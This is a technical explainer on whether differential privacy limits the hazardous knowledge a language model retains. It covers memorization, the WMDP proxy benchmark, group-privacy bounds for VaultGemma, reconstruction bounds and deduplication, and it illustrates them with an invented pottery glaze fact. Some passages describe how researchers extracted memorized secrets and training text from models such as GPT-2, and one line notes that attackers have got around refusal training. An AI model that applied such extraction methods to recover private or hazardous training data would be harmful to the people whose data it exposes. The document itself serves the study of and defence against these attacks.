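# Differential privacy as a way to limit the dangerous knowledge a trained model retains

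## Memorization, dangerous knowledge and differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from a dataset only slightly changes the probability of any outcome of a computation on that dataset. Computer scientists developed it in the 2000s so that institutions could publish figures about a population without exposing the people in it. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to training, where the records are pieces of text and the outcome is the finished model. Some of the text used to train language models contains information that could help someone cause serious harm. Because DP limits what a model learns from any one piece of text, it might also limit how much of this information the model retains. How well this works depends mostly on how many pieces of text contain the information.

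### How a model comes to store text

A language model is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). During training, software compares the network's predictions on a passage with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Over billions of passages, the network learns spelling, grammar and many facts. The procedure does not distinguish between learning a general pattern and storing a particular passage. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best possible solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Large models fall far short of this, and on average they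 predict their training text barely better than text they have never processed. But they predict some training passages much better than this average, and those are the passages an outsider can recover.

### Reciting a sentence, giving a fact, doing a task

Suppose a training set contains the sentence "The Harrowmere pottery fires its blue glaze at 1,184 degrees." (The pottery and the number are invented.) A model can retain information from this sentence in several forms.

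Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word. To test for it, researchers usually prompt the model with 50 tokens of training text and check whether it produces the next 50. Exact matching misses near-copies, such as a passage with one changed spelling. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) cites work in which also counting close matches could double the measured amount of memorization.

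Factual knowledge is the ability to give a fact in any wording. A model may answer 1,184 degrees when asked how hot the Harrowmere kiln gets for blue ware, even if no test detects copied text. In the survey's example, which uses an invented phone number, a training sentence states a man's number, and the model later links the same man to the same number in a quite different sentence. A search for copied passages finds nothing, even though the model has revealed the number.

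The ability to carry out a task is also distinct. Producing a sound blue pot means choosing a clay, mixing the glaze, raising the heat at the right rate and working out why the last batch cracked. The temperature is only one of many inputs, so a model may state it correctly and still be no help in making the pot. A model that never processed the sentence may also have learned enough about ceramics to work out a temperature that does the job. This second possibility matters because a method that limits the effect of particular documents does not limit what a model can infer from all the others.

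### One document, a handful, thousands

The same fact can be rare or common in the training data, and three cases cover most of the range.

If the glaze temperature is a single secret, it appears in only one document, such as a potter's notebook that somebody scanned and put online. If it is a fact in a handful of documents, a letter, two forum posts and an exhibition leaflet also give it, each in different words. If it is widely repeated knowledge because the glaze has become famous, it appears in thousands of handbooks, course notes and video transcripts.

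The effect of DP on what a model knows about a fact depends heavily on how many training sequences contain it. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain this most clearly in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of a language model with one billion weights, trained with DP from the start. If information about a fact occurs in a single training sequence (1,024 tokens of text), they write, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model will in general be able to provide it. They don't discuss facts that occur in a handful of sequences, where how much the model knows is a matter of degree. A weaker guarantee called group privacy covers several records together, but it loosens quickly as their number grows.

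Learning what thousands of documents say counts as a success from a privacy standpoint, because a fact that widely known is not secret. But this kind of learning may be the main problem for someone concerned with dangerous knowledge.

### What counts as hazardous, and how researchers measure it

Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Measuring how much of it a model holds is difficult because a public exam on the subject, with an answer key, would itself be a source of that knowledge. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, which consist of harmless questions that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it has hazardous knowledge.

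The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort the knowledge in a field into levels, from ordinary textbook material, which a model ought to keep, up to the dangerous material itself. The questions cover the expert knowledge in between, which is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or a component of it. They assume that a model without this expert knowledge will also lack much of the dangerous knowledge. A proxy test for the Harrowmere secret would include questions about how glazes of that type melt, but not about the temperature.

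The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, down from 4,157 in an earlier draft. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Two open models of the period, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the biosecurity questions. The *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests from the UK government, describes the benchmark as both a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge and a test of unlearning. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data.

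Li and colleagues could check whether the harmless questions stand in for more dangerous ones, because while writing the benchmark they had set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biosecurity ones, both before and after the researchers applied an unlearning method. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions work as a proxy, though it covers only two models and one of the three subjects, and the withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

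A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because WMDP tests factual knowledge and measures the ability to carry out a task only indirectly. The model may be unable to combine the facts it has learned into the steps a real project requires. Much of what WMDP covers is also widely repeated. The WMDP team drew on published research papers for the biosecurity questions and describes some of the material as easy to find online. Because of this repetition, a guarantee about any one document probably does little by itself to lower a model's WMDP score.

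### The definition of differential privacy

The standard form of the guarantee has two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). In the notation of training, and following Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

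Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole training procedure, including its random choices. D might be the training data with the potter's notebook in it, and D′ the same data without the notebook. S is any set of trained models, such as all those that output "1,184 degrees" when asked about the Harrowmere glaze. Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the chance that training on D produces a model in S. The constant e is about 2.718, and e^ε is the largest factor by which one record can multiply that chance. Delta is a small additive allowance for rare events in which that factor does not hold. The limit also applies with D and D′ swapped, so it covers decreases as well as increases.

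Smaller values of ε and δ give a stricter guarantee. If both were zero, no record could affect the model, so it could learn nothing from its data. Useful training has to let records have some effect, and ε and δ limit how much.

The technical report *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's model, with a 1,024-token sequence as the record. An epsilon of 2 gives a factor of e², or about 7.4. Suppose the notebook fits into one sequence and nothing else in the data mentions the glaze. Without the notebook, perhaps one training run in 1,000 would produce a model that guesses 1,184 by luck. With it, at most about 7.4 runs in 1,000 would. For a random nine-digit number, the chance could rise from one in a billion to at most roughly 7.5 in a billion, including delta. A secret that is hard to guess therefore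 remains very unlikely to come out, even when its chance is multiplied by 7.4.

The limit is weaker when the starting chance is high. If a tenth of training runs would produce the right answer without the notebook, at most 74% would with it. If half would, the formula gives 370%, which is no limit. A useful limit comes from applying the formula in the other direction, to the models that fail to answer. Their share can fall from 50% to no less than about 6.8%, so the share that answers can reach 93%.

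Differential privacy limits how much one training record can add to what a model learns from the rest of the data, but it doesn't limit the total the model learns. Suppose a temperature of 1,184 degrees appears in one notebook and in thousands of handbooks. If a developer deletes the notebook, the model can still learn the figure from the handbooks. The probability that it answers 1,184 degrees is nearly the same with or without the notebook, so even a very strict epsilon is compatible with a model that gives the fact every time.

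The same inequality limits membership inference, a test for whether a given text was in the training data. At an epsilon of 2, a test that wrongly flags 5% of absent texts can correctly flag a text that was present at most about 37% of the time.

### Why the guarantee survives release

DP is also attractive for models that anyone can download, because once a procedure satisfies the definition, no later processing of its output can weaken the guarantee unless that processing goes back to the original data. This follows from the formula, which covers every collection S of finished models. Someone might prompt a model a million times, read its internal activations, compress it, or train it further on unrelated text. Whatever the treatment, the finished models that would reveal the notebook's secret under it form one such collection.

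This matters because developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues note that open-weight models face a much greater risk of extraction, since an attacker has full access to the weights and can probe them for as long as they like. An output filter is useless once people run the model on their own machines, and attackers have found ways around the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. DP can't be switched off after release, because it limits how much any one record influences the weights during training.

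DP protects only the data used in the private training run. Someone with a copy of the notebook can train the released model on it, and the model will then output the temperature. Protection is similarly limited when a developer applies DP only in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The model keeps whatever it stored during its initial training, and the technical report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

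### From statistical databases to planted secrets

Differential privacy was first developed for database queries, with no connection to neural networks. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) considered a trusted server that holds a sensitive database and answers numerical queries about it. The server adds random noise to each true answer, scaled to how far any one record could shift that answer. Their guarantee had only one parameter, epsilon; a later, looser version added delta.

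Experiments with planted secrets linked differential privacy to memorization. The models were tiny by present standards, but the experiments established both the problem and the remedy. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network of about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number.

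To measure this memorization, the researchers placed artificial texts called canaries in the training data. A typical canary read "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. They ranked the planted number among all one billion possible numbers by the probability the network assigned to each. They defined exposure as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates minus the base-2 logarithm of the planted number's rank. A number the network has not memorized typically scores around 1. The maximum for nine digits is about 30, which means that the planted number ranks first, and a single insertion was enough to reach it. The researchers also extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they examined in models trained on emails from the Enron corporation. Scale offered some protection. In a commercial email-completion model trained on a billion sequences,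 a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

Standard techniques against overfitting did not prevent the memorization, but DP did. The team used DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's effect on an update and adds random noise. Ordinary training gave the canary an estimated exposure of 31. In six privately trained versions, exposure was between 1.1 and 3.2, while the test loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.17 to between 1.26 and 1.69. Epsilon ranged from 0.65 to a billion across these versions. At a billion the formal guarantee is worthless, yet the team's extraction method still failed to recover the canary. A weak bound therefore fails to rule out heavy memorization but does not show that it occurred.

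That left open whether newer, larger models had the same problem. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 did. OpenAI had trained this model, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers generated 600,000 samples and looked for those to which GPT-2 gave an unexpectedly high probability, judged against a smaller model or a file-compression program. They inspected 1,800 candidates and found that 604 contained memorized training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm against the original data. This text included names, phone numbers and a string of 87 random characters that occurred in just one document.

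That document repeated the string ten times, and the repetition seems to have mattered. Another single document listed the same web links repeatedly. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared there at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none of the links without extra hints.

Google's 2025 model, trained with differential privacy, is far larger than any model in the planted-secret experiments. Google tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorization. That result may be too favourable. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorized.

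The GPT-2 researchers had already doubted that anyone could apply DP to web text in a principled way, because a person's name and phone number may appear on more than one page. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted calls DP the only robust method known against memorization, provided that developers define precisely what they want to protect. He considers that impossible for text from the open web. The definition matters for the repeated links, which count as one record if a record is a document, but possibly as dozens if a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

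## Choosing what to protect and calculating the bound

Before private training starts, someone has to choose the privacy unit, which is whatever counts as one record in the guarantee. For example, a page that lists the same web links dozens of times could be one record or dozens. An epsilon of 2 covers far more when the unit is everything one person has written than when it is a single sentence. Calculating a limit on how likely the model is to state a particular fact also requires knowing how many units contain the fact and how likely the model would be to state it if none of them did.

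### A sequence of 1,024 tokens

For VaultGemma, Google's model trained with differential privacy, the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words of English. According to the *VaultGemma* technical report, the developers drew documents from many source datasets, which they weighted differently because the quality varied. A document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The developers then packed the text into sequences of equal length, so several short documents can share one sequence, and a long document is split across many. The guarantee applies to these sequences, and if sampling produces the same sequence twice, the two copies are separate units.

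The potter's notebook gives the invented Harrowmere glaze temperature of 1,184 degrees. If the notebook is short and the developers sampled it once, the temperature appears in one unit and the published epsilon applies to it directly. If they sampled it seven times, the temperature appears in seven units. A handbook of 30,000 tokens fills about 30 sequences each time it is sampled, so seven samplings produce more than 200 units. Only the units that mention the temperature matter for this fact, but a handbook may well give it in a recipe, a table of firings and an appendix.

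Other developers divide text into smaller records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, used sequences of 512 tokens when they fine-tuned a model on recent Wikipedia articles. They collected topics that several articles mention, so that a private model could at least in principle learn the facts. The chatbot DeepSeek, for example, appears in its own article, the company's article and a disambiguation page. They write that DP would preclude the model from learning information that appears in only one record. This slightly overstates the effect, since DP limits how far the chance of stating a fact can rise but does not hold it at zero.

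### Documents, authors and websites

A developer can choose a larger unit. If the unit is a document, the guarantee covers the whole notebook, however many sequences it fills and however often the developer sampled it. If the unit is an author, the guarantee also covers the forum posts in which the same potter mentions the temperature. The unit could also be a source, such as everything from one website, which would cover posts by different people on the same pottery forum. None of these units covers a letter, a leaflet and a forum post together if three people wrote them in three places.

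The choice of what to protect matters more when some people contribute far more records than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of training records from each sender in the Enron emails. The median sender had two and the average was about 13, but one sender had 5,049. A guarantee for each email protects the median sender reasonably well but gives the most prolific sender almost no protection. For a dataset of book summaries, the paper treats each book as the unit, with an average of 52 records per book and a maximum of 266.

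One way to protect a whole sender is to keep at most a fixed number of emails from each person, discard the rest and rely on group privacy. Another is to change DP-SGD so that each training step averages the effects of one sender's emails and then limits the average. Each sender then counts as a single record, however many emails they wrote. The same change would work for documents or websites. However, a dataset contains fewer senders than emails, so the noise is larger relative to what the model can learn from them. When emails are discarded instead, the number kept affects how well the model predicts. In an experiment at an epsilon of 1, keeping five emails per sender gave better predictions than keeping two, which left the model too little text, or ten, which required too much noise.

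A larger privacy unit helps with a hazardous fact when the copies share an origin, such as a handbook that the developers sampled seven times or an enthusiast who posts the same recipe on a forum every month. It does little when many people have written about the fact independently, which is how most technical knowledge spreads. Web text also often lacks reliable information about who wrote it, so a developer may be unable to apply an author-level unit even where it would help.

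### Why a fact has no edges

The more basic objection is that no unit of text matches a secret. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that DP gives meaningful protection only to information with clear borders, and that information in text rarely has them. In their main example, Alice writes to Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce in a separate conversation. Deleting every message Alice wrote, or even her whole conversation with Bob, leaves the secret in Bob's message to Charlie. Bob's question about custody never mentions a divorce, but any reader would infer one.

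A developer also cannot assume that information stops being sensitive once enough people have repeated it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. Their emails would have contained the same secrets in hundreds of different wordings. Similarly, employees constantly share a company's credit card number with each other, but it remains private to everyone else.

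Brown and colleagues write about privacy, but their argument applies at least as well to hazardous facts. Alice would prefer people not to discuss her divorce, whereas nobody has a similar interest in keeping a kiln temperature out of conversation. Potters will convert the temperature to Fahrenheit, round it, or write that Harrowmere goes "eighty-four over the usual eleven hundred".

The ideal would be what Brown and colleagues call "secret-level" privacy, a guarantee that the model hardly changes when a piece of private information is added or removed wherever it occurs. For a hazardous fact, the unit of protection would be all the training records that contain the fact, in whatever wording, taken together. But somebody would have to find those records, and DP is attractive partly because it works without anyone identifying what is sensitive. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022)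 assumes that somebody has marked the secrets in the text. Its definition compares training on a marked stretch of text with training on a blank in its place, and one version covers every occurrence of a secret at once. A program that blanks out all the marked text meets this definition perfectly, with epsilon and delta both at zero.

The same goes for a hazardous fact. A developer who could list every supporting record could delete them all, which is simpler and works better than limiting their joint influence. DP is more useful for the records that a filter misses. If the filter removes thousands of handbooks but misses two forum posts, the guarantee has to cover only two records instead of thousands, and it still limits their joint influence to some extent.

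### From one record to several

To cover several records, apply the definition of DP once for each. Start with a dataset that contains no supporting records and add them one at a time. Let p₀ be the chance that training on the first dataset produces a model that states the fact, p₁ the chance after adding one record, and so on up to p_k after k records. The definition gives the first step:

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ

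The second step applies the same inequality to p₁, and then substitutes the first line:

p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀ + δ × (1 + e^ε)

Each further record multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k records,

p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The terms in the last bracket form a geometric series, whose sum is (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A method that satisfies DP with ε and δ for one record therefore satisfies it for k records with

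kε and δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records, but because it appears in an exponent, the limit on the probability loosens exponentially. Delta also grows exponentially.

VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so each additional sequence multiplies the limit by about 7.4. The table applies the formula to three kinds of information. The first is a fact that a model would get right in one of every 1,000 training runs without any supporting record, perhaps by a lucky guess. The others are random numbers of nine and thirty digits, which a model would almost never guess.

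| Sequences containing it | Fact with a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 | Random nine-digit number | Random thirty-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% | 7.5 in a billion | 0.11 in a billion |
| 2 | 5.5% | 56 in a billion | 0.9 in a billion |
| 3 | 40% | 410 in a billion | 7 in a billion |
| 4 | no limit | 3 in a million | 51 in a billion |
| 10 | no limit | 49% | 0.84% |
| 11 | no limit | no limit | 6.2% |
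| 12 | no limit | no limit | 46% |
| 13 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%. For the ordinary fact, this first happens at four copies, where the formula gives 298%. The Harrowmere temperature has five copies (in a notebook, a letter, two forum posts and a leaflet), so it is past that point. A single short notebook that the developers sampled seven times is also past it.

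Each extra random digit lowers the starting chance tenfold, which allows slightly more than one further copy. The gain stops at about eleven digits, because delta then dominates. The starting chance of a thirty-digit number is so small that it remains negligible even when multiplied by e²⁰, about 485 million, so almost all of the 0.84% at ten copies comes from the delta term.

### How loose these figures are

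The table shows what follows from VaultGemma's two published numbers and nothing else. The real protection is probably much better, for several reasons.

The smallest correction comes from applying the definition again to the models that fail to state the fact. After three copies of the ordinary fact, at least 59.7% of training runs still produce a model that fails. A fourth copy can reduce that share by a factor of at most 7.4, so at least 8% still fail and at most 92% succeed. The same reasoning gives a limit of 93% for thirteen copies of the thirty-digit number. The limit therefore never disappears, but a limit of 92% would reassure few people.

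A single pair of epsilon and delta also describes a training run poorly. Any run of DP-SGD satisfies a range of pairs, with a larger epsilon where delta is smaller. Together, these pairs form a curve that gives the highest possible success for each starting chance. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares the two descriptions for an image classifier with an epsilon of 8. Under the curve's bound, a membership test that wrongly flags 10% of absent records can correctly flag at most 61% of those present. The single pair only guarantees a limit of 99.95%.

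Gomez and colleagues propose reporting one number, μ. It is the distance between two bell curves of unit width that are as hard to tell apart as the models trained with and without a record. An epsilon of 2 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of about 0.5. A starting chance of 50% can then rise to 69%, whereas the single pair of epsilon and delta would permit 93%. Readers cannot simply apply this conversion to VaultGemma, because the rule of thumb is that the bell curves fit well when the noise is at least twice the limit on one record's effect, and VaultGemma's noise was only 0.61 times that limit.

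Using only one pair of epsilon and delta weakens the delta column of the calculation most. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that a single pair with a delta above zero does not by itself exclude catastrophic failure. VaultGemma's pair would also hold for a procedure that published each training sequence in full with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, such a procedure would publish one or two sequences on average. DP-SGD does not do this, but the formula has to allow for it, and each additional copy multiplies the allowance.

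For groups of records, it is best to analyse the training method directly instead of using the chain. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) does this for DP-SGD. Each training step uses a random batch, so the number of the k records in it is also random, and is usually zero when batches are a small part of the data. Each of the k records in the batch can shift the update by no more than the fixed limit, and DP-SGD then adds noise to the total. Ganesh calculates how distinguishable the results are with and without the k records, and combines this over all the steps.

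In his tests of direct accounting, with 2,000 steps that each used 1% of the data, epsilon grew almost in proportion to the number of records, even when epsilon had reached about 50. With chaining, it grew exponentially at the same delta. Chaining increases delta with each added record, so a delta of one in a million for the group requires a far smaller delta for one record, which means a larger epsilon. At the lowest noise he plotted, standard software reported an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more. Direct accounting has a greater advantage for larger groups and lower noise, but it requires the settings of the training run, while chaining requires only epsilon and delta.

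*Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using the bell curves. In general, μ for a group of k records is k times its value for one record. In the version of DP-SGD the paper analyses, it grows only with the square root of k, because sampling scatters the records over different steps.

The *VaultGemma* technical report gives no figure for groups, but its published settings allow a rough estimate. The developers ran 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each. If the data consisted of 12.7 billion sequences, a given sequence had a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of entering each step. With the published noise, the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then about 0.036 between models trained with and without four supporting sequences. The chance of any outcome can rise by at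 most the square root of the product of the divergence and the starting chance. If one run in 1,000 would get a fact right without the supporting sequences, the limit with four copies is about 0.7%. The chain gives about the same limit for one copy and no useful limit for four. The estimate depends on the sampling probability, which the developers did not publish, but a factor of two either way would not change the overall conclusion.

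Even an exact bound describes the worst case. To show that his bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, Ganesh constructs an artificial task in which all k records change one weight in the same direction by the maximum amount allowed, and an observer sees every training step. Five texts that mention a temperature in passing, each in different words, are unlikely to affect the weights so uniformly. As with the planted canaries, a calculation that gives "no limit" doesn't show that the model learned the fact. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models learn a fact only after several exposures to it.

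### Recovering a record from the weights

The outcome considered so far is a model stating a fact when asked. Anyone who holds the weights can try cleverer methods, and reconstruction bounds limit the success of all of them. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) describes an attacker who has the trained model, knows how the developers trained it, and has every training record except one, which the attacker tries to work out.

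Some success is possible without looking at the model at all, by making the best guess from background knowledge. Call the probability that this guess is right κ. Balle and colleagues prove that if delta is zero, no attack on the model can succeed with a probability above

κ × e^ε

This is the definition of DP, applied to the models from which the attack would extract the right answer and averaged over the record's possible contents. They also prove a version for the looser kinds of DP that training methods such as DP-SGD provide.

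Their definition lets the analyst choose how close an answer must be to count as a success, which matters for technical facts. Suppose an attacker knows only that the Harrowmere temperature is a whole number from 1,000 to 1,300 degrees, and considers all 301 equally likely. A blind guess is exactly right 0.33% of the time, and an epsilon of 2 limits an attack on the model to a 2.5% chance of success. If anything within five degrees would fire the glaze properly, eleven of the 301 values will do. The blind guess then works 3.7% of the time, and the same epsilon gives a limit of 27% because the information is easier to guess.

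At the other extreme, an attacker who knows little about a 1,000-token text has almost no chance of guessing it word for word, and that chance stays very small even when multiplied by a large e^ε. Balle and colleagues show that a large epsilon can still prevent reconstruction, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of independent values in the record. In their experiments on image classifiers, their reconstruction attack failed even at values of epsilon far too large to rule out membership inference. A weak guarantee may therefore be enough to stop a model from reciting a handbook but do little to stop it from revealing a single critical number in that handbook.

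Conversely, if a training method prevents exact reconstruction even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to two candidates, whichever two they are, then it must satisfy DP. A weaker form of protection is therefore not enough for a developer who fears an attacker with that much background knowledge.

Reconstruction bounds are also tighter when they take the settings of the training run into account. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits for 100 steps, with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. The attacker had to pick the missing image from ten candidates, so a blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. When each step used about 1% of the data, no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time. When each step used nearly all of it, with the noise adjusted to keep epsilon the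 same, the limit was about 35%. Their best attack succeeded roughly 15% and 32% of the time, close to these limits. A bound calculated from epsilon and delta alone would have been 98% in both cases. Two models with the same epsilon and delta can therefore differ considerably in how much an attacker can recover from them.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) show in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that one formula bounds an attacker's success at reconstruction, at guessing a single attribute of a record, and at picking out an individual in the data. The bound comes from the full curve, at the point given by the blind guess. They applied the formula to the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which had an epsilon of 10.6. Under the older analysis, the bound on an attacker's gain over a blind guess of an attribute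 was more than 99 percentage points. Under theirs, it is 52.

All of these results concern one missing unit. When a fact appears in several units, the calculation needs the group version of the guarantee, and the attacker has correspondingly more information to use.

### What the rest of the data gives away

Everything above takes the starting chance as given, and DP does not lower it. Both that chance and the attacker's κ include whatever a model can infer from the other records, such as general books on ceramics.

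A model can infer a fact from records that don't state it, and neither a larger unit nor deleting every record that states the fact prevents this. Suppose one web page reports that Harrowmere copied its blue glaze and its firing from the Pellwick pottery (also invented), and another gives Pellwick's temperature as 1,184 degrees. Neither page states the fact about Harrowmere, so neither is a supporting record, but a model that has learned both can infer it. If a developer counts both pages in k, the records from which a model could infer Pellwick's temperature should count too, as should the sources of the story about the copying. Brown and colleagues describe the same difficulty with software that removes private details from text. Someone may still infer the secret from what remains, and removing enough to prevent that could make the text useless.

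The starting chance is also hard to measure. The direct way is to find all the supporting records and train a second model without them. An easier way is to use a model whose training data predates the fact. Ramesh and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and no training data from after 2020. They had it write encyclopedia articles on topics whose Wikipedia pages appeared later, and a program checked each claim against the real page. For recent AI products, most of which are newer than GPT-J's training data, 33% of the claims were correct. For scientific topics, 52% were correct, probably because other texts had already discussed many of the concepts.

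Some of those correct claims will have been generalities that fit almost any article, and the automatic checker did not always agree with human judges. But ordinary, non-private training on the pages raised the scores only to 38% and 56%, so the model could already produce most of what it got right about these topics without the pages. No privacy guarantee for the pages would have limited what it could already produce.

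## Removing duplicates and other ways to reduce memorization without a guarantee

The bound on what a privately trained model can reveal about a fact loosens with every extra copy of that fact, so an obvious first step is to remove duplicates before training. Web text contains many of them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a standard collection of 360 million web pages. C4's creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

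### Finding exact copies

Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one long string and build a suffix array. This array lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts repeated text side by side. Here, the second and third endings both begin with "ana", which occurs twice in the word.

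A program can then find every repeat by comparing each entry in the list with the next. When two neighbouring entries begin with the same 50 or more tokens, it deletes the repeated passage from one place. For C4, about 350 gigabytes of text, building the array took under 12 hours on one large machine, and deleting the repeats took less than another hour.

The 50-token threshold is deliberately cautious. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common because ordinary phrases recur. Lee and colleagues inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled that length for safety. This threshold protects ordinary phrases from deletion, but also most statements of fact. For example, "The Harrowmere pottery fires its blue glaze at 1,184 degrees" is well under 50 tokens. If a thousand websites carried that sentence word for word, each with different text around it, the procedure would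 leave every copy in place.

### Finding near-copies

Many web pages repeat each other with small changes, such as a different date or place name. To find them, Lee and colleagues break each document into all its runs of five consecutive words and measure the overlap between two documents, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (runs in both documents) / (different runs in either document)

Suppose one page consists of the Harrowmere sentence and another has the same sentence with "workshop" in place of "pottery". Each sentence has ten words and therefore six runs. The changed word is in three of them, so the two sentences share three runs and have nine different runs between them. Their Jaccard index is 3/9, or about 0.33.

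Calculating the index for every pair of documents would again take too long, so a method called MinHash first picks out the promising pairs. A hash function turns each five-word run into an arbitrary number, and the program records only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard index, s. Lee and colleagues use 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, and they examine a pair further only if all 20 numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

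1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

A pair's chance of passing is about 99.5% for an index of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.04% for 0.5. For the pairs that pass, the program calculates the actual index and a second similarity score, based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. It treats the documents as duplicates if both exceed 0.8.

That standard catches only lightly edited copies. A page of 400 words has 396 five-word runs, and an isolated change to one word alters five of them. Nine such changes spread across the page leave 351 shared runs out of 441, for an index just under 0.8. Someone who copies a recipe and rewords one sentence in each paragraph could easily make more than nine changes.

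The near-duplicate method flagged about 3% of the pages in C4 and 14% of the articles in RealNews, a collection of news text. The 50-token method flagged 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% of those in RealNews.

### How much less the models copy

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9% for the original, 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact removal. After two passes, it was 1.6%, 0.26% and 0.17%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original, or better.

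A later paper, *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022), explains why removing copies works so well. On average, models reproduced a 100-character sequence that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Cutting ten copies to one therefore reduces reproduction by much more than a factor of ten. In a million samples, a model trained on C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while a model trained on the deduplicated version produced 68,090.

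In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled the rate of copying, whatever the number of duplicates. The copying that remained after deduplication could still be detected. One membership test, which compares the model's predictions with those of another model, distinguished copied from original output with a score of 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a separate test, the same method recognised 10% of generated sequences that had occurred only once in training, while wrongly flagging one new text in 1,000.

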